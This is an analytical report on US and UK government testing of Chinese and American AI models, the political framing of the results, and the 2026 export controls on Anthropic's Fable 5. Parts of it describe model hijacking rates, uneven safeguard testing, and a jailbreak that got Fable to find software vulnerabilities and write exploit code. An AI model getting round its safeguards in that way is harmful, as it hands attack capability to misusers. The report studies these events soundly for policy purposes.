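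CAISI's second evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, was narrower. In November 2025, the month of the model's release, CAISI tested it on eight capability benchmarks and for political content, but published no results on cost, hijacking or harmful requests. Kimi scored below GPT-5 on seven of the eight benchmarks. The gap was widest on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, with 93.1% against 91.8%.

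CAISI called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. This understates the improvement. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, the other hacking benchmark, compared with 36.7% for V3.1.

For the third evaluation, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure a faulty set-up was not lowering the model's scores. It also gave all the models the same agent software and the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The table compares V4 Pro with the strongest American model in the evaluation, ordered by the gap between them.

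| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
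| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

CAISI combined these scores into a single number for each model with item response theory, a method from exam research. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

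Finally, CAISI looked for an older American model of similar ability. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind the frontier.

### What officials made of the numbers

The September 2025 release stated its conclusion in the title and quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick before giving any scores. He described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His claim was fair for hacking, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

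South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) then presented Lutnick's language as though it were a finding, stating that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". In NIST's release, those words appear in Lutnick's statement and in the description of CAISI's mandate, but not among the key findings.

Budd, the senator who asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, also generalised too far when he wrote in June 2026 that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped developers to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Such generalisations can go out of date quickly. A few weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. GLM-5.2 also withstood more of CAISI's own attacks than other open-weight models did, though fewer than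 the closed American models did.

CAISI's later reports have neutral titles and no quotations from ministers. The key findings on V4 Pro include its low cost, and the GLM-5.2 assessment describes that model as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. If politics had determined the findings, these favourable statements would probably have been left out.

### The test of Communist Party narratives

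CAISI's most political test measured how far models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In 2025 CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions on politically sensitive subjects, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. iHLS, a technology news site, reported that CAISI asked them in both English and Chinese. CAISI counted the narratives in the answers that it considered inaccurate and misleading.

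NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as the American ones, but the underlying rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), citing the full study, reports that V3.1 echoed party lines in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. These rates apply only to questions like those in the test, which CAISI chose because they were sensitive.

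For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI expanded the set of questions and the list of narratives, and called the resulting measure the "CCP alignment score". The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answer agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, as did R1-0528. Its score was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with September's.

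The differences between languages are the most useful part of this result, and a single score for the whole model would have hidden them. A Spanish-speaking user would rarely see the problem, while a firm serving Chinese speakers would see it often.

CAISI also presented the score as a measure of censorship, with a higher score meaning a more censored model, but this confuses censorship with agreement with talking points. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is censoring, but by CAISI's definition it would presumably score low because it has not agreed with any talking point. A model that defends the government's account at length would score high even if it refused nothing. A developer might want to know about both faults, but they need different fixes.

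CAISI gave American models the same test, but every narrative on its list was the Chinese party's, and none of its published reports contains a comparable test of American narratives. An American model could score close to zero and still give Washington's version of every dispute between the two countries. The Action Plan had ordered only the test for Chinese narratives. There is a case for examining Chinese models more closely, since Chinese regulators test models for political content, which makes any agreement with the party less likely to be an accident. That does not justify omitting a test for American narratives, particularly when the government wants foreign buyers to trust the result.

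Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave American, Chinese and European models more than 400 international crisis scenarios for their study *Hawkish AI?* and recorded how aggressive a response each model recommended. DeepSeek-V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, but it resembled two other American models, Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama, as well as Alibaba's Qwen2. All the models recommended tougher policies when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia and China.

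CSIS nevertheless subtitled the study "Uncovering DeepSeek's Foreign Policy Biases" and, in the introduction, described the hawkishness as something seen in other Chinese models. The study's results do not divide the models by country. CSIS is a private think tank that does not answer to a minister, but its headline went beyond its data in much the same way as the government's had.

### Which rivals, and which benchmarks

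Most of the American models that CAISI used for comparison are closed, so customers can use them only through a company's service. A hospital that wanted to keep its data on its own machines in 2025 could not choose GPT-5, and its American option was an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. In CAISI's December table, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking ones, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. CAISI's key findings of September 2025 had compared DeepSeek's capabilities only with the best American model.

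That comparison is appropriate for judging which country is ahead but not for advising buyers, and NIST addressed its warnings partly to application developers and consumers.

A sceptic could also object to the choice of benchmarks. Three of the nine accounted for nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit, and CAISI had developed two of those three. CAISI also gave the five fields equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each and software engineering had two, so the three benchmarks with the widest gaps carried about half of the weight.

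CAISI has good answers to the suspicion that it picked tests on which American models would win. It committed to the suite before seeing any results. The private ARC Prize Foundation, which has no stake in the government's case, made the abstract puzzles, and V4 Pro did badly on those as well. CAISI's July report describes the hacking set as public, whereas PortBench and the ARC puzzles are held-out benchmarks. A model that does well on familiar tests and poorly on unfamiliar ones has probably learnt some of the familiar answers. CAISI also used Z.ai's own prompt when it gave GLM-5.2 the mathematics tests. The scores would have been 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a tester trying to make a rival look bad would have left it out.

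The equal weighting is harder to defend, because there is no reason to give abstract puzzles exactly the same weight as all of software engineering. But CAISI published the weights, so readers who prefer different ones can see which way the result would move.

### Open weights without a provider's filters

When a company offers a closed model to the public, it usually adds filters around the model that block dangerous requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusals that the developer trained into it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters on its own servers, and warned that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". The American models had their filters on for the safeguard tests.

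Critics can say that CAISI compared models with safety filters to models without them. CAISI replies that it ran the models as people would actually use them, since anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 runs it without the filters. CAISI could have added that users can also remove an open model's trained refusals, so its test may understate the danger. For people who use DeepSeek's own app, though, the test may overstate it. In its September 2025 summary, NIST gave the figures of 94% and 8% without mentioning how CAISI had run either side's models, so readers could not tell which kind of use the figures applied to.

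In the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters switched off, because refusals would hide what a model can do. Leaving the filters on for the safety tests and off for the capability tests makes sense for each test, but it gave the American models the more flattering configuration both times. A reader who compares the two sets of results will picture an American model that is as capable as the unfiltered version and as safe as the filtered one, but no such model is available to the public.

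The same applies to the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The American models ran without filters, so their lead in hacking shows what American companies can build. It is weaker evidence of which model would be more useful to a criminal, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and anyone would soon be able to download it.

### Cost

The most surprising claim in the September 2025 evaluation was that DeepSeek, known for being cheap, cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models". The evidence was a comparison with one model, which cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. A thrifty buyer would also choose the cheapest rival that can do the job, and the finding may well have been right. But the heading referred to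 American models in the plural, and the comparison showed only that one was cheaper.

In 2026 CAISI explained how it had chosen the American model to compare with V4 Pro. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could use, and ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. This reversed the previous year's message. CAISI's key findings called V4 Pro "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability", but this claim also rests on a comparison with a single model.

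The method also leaves out money spent on failed attempts, because CAISI counted spending only on tasks that both models solved. It used the developers' list prices, which are of little use to a company that would run the model on its own machines.

### Adoption counted as a risk

NIST used adoption in two opposite ways in its 2025 summary. It said DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption, then listed the rapid growth of DeepSeek's use among the findings of a report on "shortcomings and risks". Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, so the growth started from a low base.

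Any defects in a model matter more if it is popular, so CAISI could defend the statistic even though popularity is not itself a defect. CAISI also did not report only alarming figures. It noted that Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded only 10% as many times in its first month as R1 was.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, takes the argument further and treats dependence on Chinese models as a danger in itself. The chairmen compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and the government later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The committees' investigators collected documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that firms choose Chinese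 models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance.

This worry would remain even if every Chinese model passed every safety test, so CAISI's results can neither confirm nor refute it. The report also shows that the direction of a finding can matter little to the politics. In 2025 Lutnick cited DeepSeek's weakness as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI. By November 2026 the two committees were arguing for much the same conclusion by citing the strength of Chinese models and denying that they remained safely six months behind. Both arguments can be sound, since a weak model may be insecure and a strong one may be dangerous, but an official who would draw the same conclusion from either result is not relying on the test.

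### Two months behind, or eight?

How far China lags behind has become a political question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up. Both can be true, since China could be behind and still narrowing the gap.

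Estimates from the spring and summer of 2026 range from two months to eight:

| Whose estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro with American models, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with the American frontier, across five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models with the frontier | About 4 months |
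| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking only | About 4 months |

*The two figures for July from CAISI are the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the American model CAISI judged most similar.*

The first two rows concern the same model and differ only because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro is almost level with the best American models in mathematics and far behind in hacking. Item response theory assumes that one underlying ability explains all of a model's scores. When a model's performance is this uneven, its place on the scale depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

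Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead measured how long it takes for an ability to become freely downloadable, since its figure is for open models from any country and the leading American models are closed. For somebody worried about misuse, this delay matters more than which country is ahead.

UK AISI's estimate also compares open models with closed ones on hacking tasks, whereas CAISI averaged results across five fields. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 fall within or at the edge of the British range. The two governments' testers therefore disagree less than the figures "eight months" and "four to seven" suggest, and much of the remaining difference comes from testing different models at different times.

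The lag between Chinese and American models shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again when an American company responds. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An estimate based on a new Chinese model's release date will usually be lower than an average over the year. CAISI described eight months as roughly the usual American lead.

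The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The technology site read the chart in the V4 Pro report as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with the steady gap on Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI's text does not claim that the gap is widening. Two months later, after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing, CAISI released results that implied a shorter lag. This suggests that it was not consistently trying to exaggerate how far behind China was.

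### Replies from China and checks by others

Chinese developers have mostly defended their models by publishing their own benchmark results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI printed that claim beside its own finding that the model fell well short of even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot's results put Kimi K3 generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

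Chinese state media prefer to judge models on performance relative to price. Global Times' *China’s AI models narrowing performance gap, highlighted by cost efficiency* reported that Chinese experts, commenting on a brokerage's study, said investors now care less about raw benchmarks than about good performance at a low price. The article did not address CAISI's evaluations. It acknowledged that Chinese models still face difficulties with frontier research, advanced chips and global trust over data.

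Chinese tests lend some support to CAISI's concern about safeguards. CAICT, a state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) in July 2025 and put nine of them at medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT used its own scale and tests, so its ratings do not replicate CAISI's percentages, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as American propaganda.

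The joint assessment of Kimi K3 comes closer to a replication, because a second government endorsed the results. NIST reported that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. On 41 hacking tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the American models averaged 20. The testers also reran GLM-5.2 on those tasks and reported a score of 24%, close to the 21.4% that CAISI alone had reported earlier that month.

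Outsiders can download V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks, and CAISI has published most of the settings they would need. However, they cannot repeat PortBench, and they cannot check the American results in the K3 comparison because the report did not name the American models, as *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) pointed out. Those models averaged 76.2% on the hacking tasks, compared with 32.2% for K3.

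## The Fable 5 export controls

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order on testing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. Officials believed users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for every customer and restored them on 1 July. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) called the export controls the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. None of CAISI's published reports covers either model.

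### A quarrel older than the models

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening people about AI to win regulation that favoured the company.

A dispute over military contracts followed in early 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American business. Anthropic sued. A federal judge blocked enforcement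 of Trump's order in March, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The list of organisations then caused a dispute. The administration approved 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

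### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy had mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call on another subject, they sent him to Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It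 is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a "national security threat". Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

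Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

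### What the government knew, and who had checked it

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick's letter did not describe this or any other specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

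The NSA is the only agency known to have looked at Amazon's findings before the controls. A White House official told Politico, in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, that officials had run the findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". The NSA had about a day, and it is unclear whether it repeated Amazon's tests or only read the report. No public record shows that CAISI tested the jailbreak before 12 June. Anthropic says that the US government and UK AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and that no tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

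Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had a strong reason to want this result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

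The government could argue that a jailbreak matters because of what it reveals about the safeguard, and that someone who gets one forbidden answer may soon get a worse one. Anthropic said it had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had got past the filters only within that margin. Testing how much further the technique could go would settle the disagreement, but the government has published no such test.

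Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second reason for the controls, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was or how the White House knew. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had never raised the matter with it.

CAISI tested the safeguards after the shutdown, but the public knows its findings only from secondhand accounts. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing only days before the controls, so Anthropic,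 which made Fable, is the main public source on the government's tests of it.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The accounts partly overlap, since Anthropic openly disputed that the problem was serious and left the models running until the letter came. They differ on whether the company offered to fix the jailbreak anyway.

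Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. The complaint is weak because the order's testing process was voluntary and, as the Brennan Center pointed out, Lutnick acted before that process could have started. Anthropic may have ignored the spirit of the order by releasing Fable a week after it was issued, but there was no procedure to follow.

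Anthropic's claim that it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable also needs caution. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, which is weaker than explicit approval. But if the administration knew the release date and did not object, it has little credibility in calling the release reckless.

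Some of the officials' remarks had little to do with software. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one told Axios, adding that those who had wanted to give the company a chance now felt "they screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". The source suggested that if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the answer might be for Anthropic to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Officials were also annoyed that the company had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat".

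Trust is a legitimate concern in such a decision, because a government that relies on a developer's account of its own safeguards has to ask whether the developer plays down problems. Anthropic's additions to the Mythos list had given officials some reason to wonder, and that doubt is a reason to test more. But an expert's supposed party affiliation has no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous, and objecting to her on that ground is plainly partisan framing.

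### A fix and a set of promises

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The heads of the agencies involved gradually approved the changes.

Ghaffary and Eastland report that Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentioned Anthropic's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and its agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). No published standard defines what a model must do to earn such approval. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the original letter rested on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress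 had not designed the powers it cited for publicly accessible AI systems.

It is hard to tell how much of the settlement was technical. If CAISI and the NSA did reject the first changes, a show of goodwill was not enough to end the controls. But the promises about future models did not make Fable safer. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside the government's testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This will probably make the tests better informed, but it also makes the testers more dependent on a company they are supposed to judge.

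### Does Anthropic gain from fear?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture usually means that a large company exaggerates a danger so that lawmakers will pass rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Good evidence for the charge would be warnings that independent testers could not confirm, or proposed rules that burdened competitors more than Anthropic.

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it wants strong regulation to follow. Newcomers might then have to meet a standard that the largest companies wrote. However, Anthropic has invited other developers to join and asks that the rules apply equally to all frontier developers, including itself. Its warnings also serve as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very good. Kahn (2026) reports in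 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the security researcher Peter Girnus said a company that keeps calling its product a "munition" in its publicity should expect officials to believe it eventually.

The evidence on the warnings themselves mostly weighs against the charge, at least for hacking. UK AISI, which does not profit from Anthropic's sales, tested the first Mythos model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones. Sacks himself came close to conceding this in April, when he said that one always had to ask whether a warning from Anthropic was part of its "Chicken Little routine", but that the cyber risk was "more on the real side", Boak and O'Brien reported. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos from most customers, though this is weaker evidence because a company may accept a loss now for an advantage later.

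Proof of a commercial motive would not show that a warning was false. A firm that sells smoke alarms has an interest in warning people about house fires, but the danger is real. As with any biased adviser, the listener should give the warning less weight and look for evidence from someone else.

In June Anthropic had a financial reason to play down the danger, because it needed Fable back on sale, and it said that the jailbreak was minor. Anyone who had discounted its earlier warnings because it stood to profit from them should have discounted this reassurance too. The administration acted on a fear of Mythos-class models that Anthropic had done much to spread, but rejected the company's view of how well it had contained the danger.

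### Motive

Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote on the first night that he could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The White House denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

OpenAI's treatment is the best evidence for the security explanation. Later in June the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit that month. An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The government still treated the two companies unequally, making a request to OpenAI before its release but giving Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. Some of that difference is because Fable was already in public use, and officials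 say they first asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily.

The NSA's earlier push for controls can support either explanation. It suggests that security officials were worried well before the angry phone calls of 12 June, but also that Amazon's report was more the occasion for the controls than their cause. The controls also covered Mythos 5, which was never meant to have most of Fable's safeguards, so a way round those safeguards reveals little about it. Worry about who could use Mythos explains its inclusion better than the jailbreak does.

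The hostile remarks show that some officials took a technical disagreement as an insult. They don't show that the insult caused the decision, because most came from unnamed people after it was made. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, reportedly over his time at Anthropic, but that shows only that the hostility began before Fable. Better evidence would be whatever the NSA wrote about Amazon's findings before the letter went out and CAISI's results on Fable's original safeguards, neither of which has been published. If the NSA had found that the jailbreak unlocked abilities that other models lacked, the government had a sound reason to act, even if its officials were hostile. If CAISI found that the original safeguards were already good enough, the models' 18 days offline would be much harder to explain.

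## The United Kingdom: a new name and continued publication

UK AISI also tested Fable 5 before its release, and it kept publishing through the summer of 2026, when CAISI released little. It too had changed its name and narrowed its remit, four months before CAISI did.

### What the 2025 announcement took out

When the UK government founded the institute in November 2023, it listed four areas under the heading "Evaluation priorities": abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over AI. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and trust in institutions. At the launch, the government promised to explore "all the risks" and named bias and misinformation first.

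Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it to Parliament in two documents that are not quite consistent. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The letter sets a rule where the statement describes existing practice, and the rule is vague because Kyle did not say whether "issues such as" bias included privacy, manipulation or effects on democracy.

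Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its first published results mostly support this. They covered five models in four areas, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (May 2024), and bias was not one of them. After the renaming, the institute kept loss of control, the least conventional item on the 2023 list. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from March, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that many experts took this risk seriously and that the institute was researching it.

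| Area in the 2023 remit | In the first published results (May 2024)? | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as hacking and weapons | Yes | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Effects on society, including bias | No | Bias and freedom of speech excluded, the rest unclear |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Kept |
| Loss of control | In part, through tests of autonomy | Kept |

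Kyle's department went further than he did. A spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This is wrong about bias, at least on paper, because the government had put biased outputs on a list of priorities. Freedom of speech does not appear on that list.

The institute had barely started on its plan to study bias when the announcement excluded the subject from its work. If critics ask when it will get to bias, a minister can now reply that this is not the institute's job. Dropping the subject would look worse if the institute had just published an awkward finding about bias, but it had published none.

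Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for such harms (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a scheme that supports ways of reducing it and through work on the responsible adoption of AI. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models before release, so his answer only partly addresses Birtwistle's concern.

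Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared it would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms. The institute never had power over those decisions, although its founding paper suggested that it might build tools to examine training data for bias.

### Was it meant to please Washington?

Kyle spoke less than a month after the Trump administration took office. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the change as a sign that Britain, like the United States, would rely on innovation with little regulation. The timing supports this interpretation, because Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration.

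The wording also supports this interpretation. The promise not to work on freedom of speech did not change the tests. Its main use was to reassure people who suspected that AI safety was censorship under another name, a complaint Lutnick made when he renamed the American institute in June. But Britain has its own disputes about online speech, so Kyle may have been thinking of British voters.

There is also a good deal of evidence against the idea. The government said it did not sign in Paris because the text was too vague on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its foundation under the previous government, said in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* that its focus had been on security from the start. In his statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking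 security risks seriously, but he also committed the institute to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He warned that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them, which is an odd thing to stress if the aim was to flatter an administration impatient with talk of AI risk.

No published document shows that Washington asked for the change. Ministers probably chose words they knew Washington would like, and the institute lost little by the change.

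### No law protects it

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. But it has no statute of its own, so Kyle could change its name and remit in a speech, much as Lutnick did for its US counterpart in a press statement.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench (non-party) peer, warned in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 that a British government in three years' time could repurpose or close the institute "overnight" if it shared the American president's view of AI governance (Hansard, 2026). He had proposed a bill to make the institute an independent statutory body that would advise Parliament as well as the government, but the bill did not win a place in the ballot for private members' bills. A government with a majority could still repurpose or close a statutory body, but it would first have to argue for the change in Parliament.

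Instead the institute has moved closer to the Prime Minister. In July 2026 the government broke up Kyle's old department and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. The units that test AI and those that promote it therefore still answer to the same department, as they did in 2023, but that department now serves the Prime Minister.

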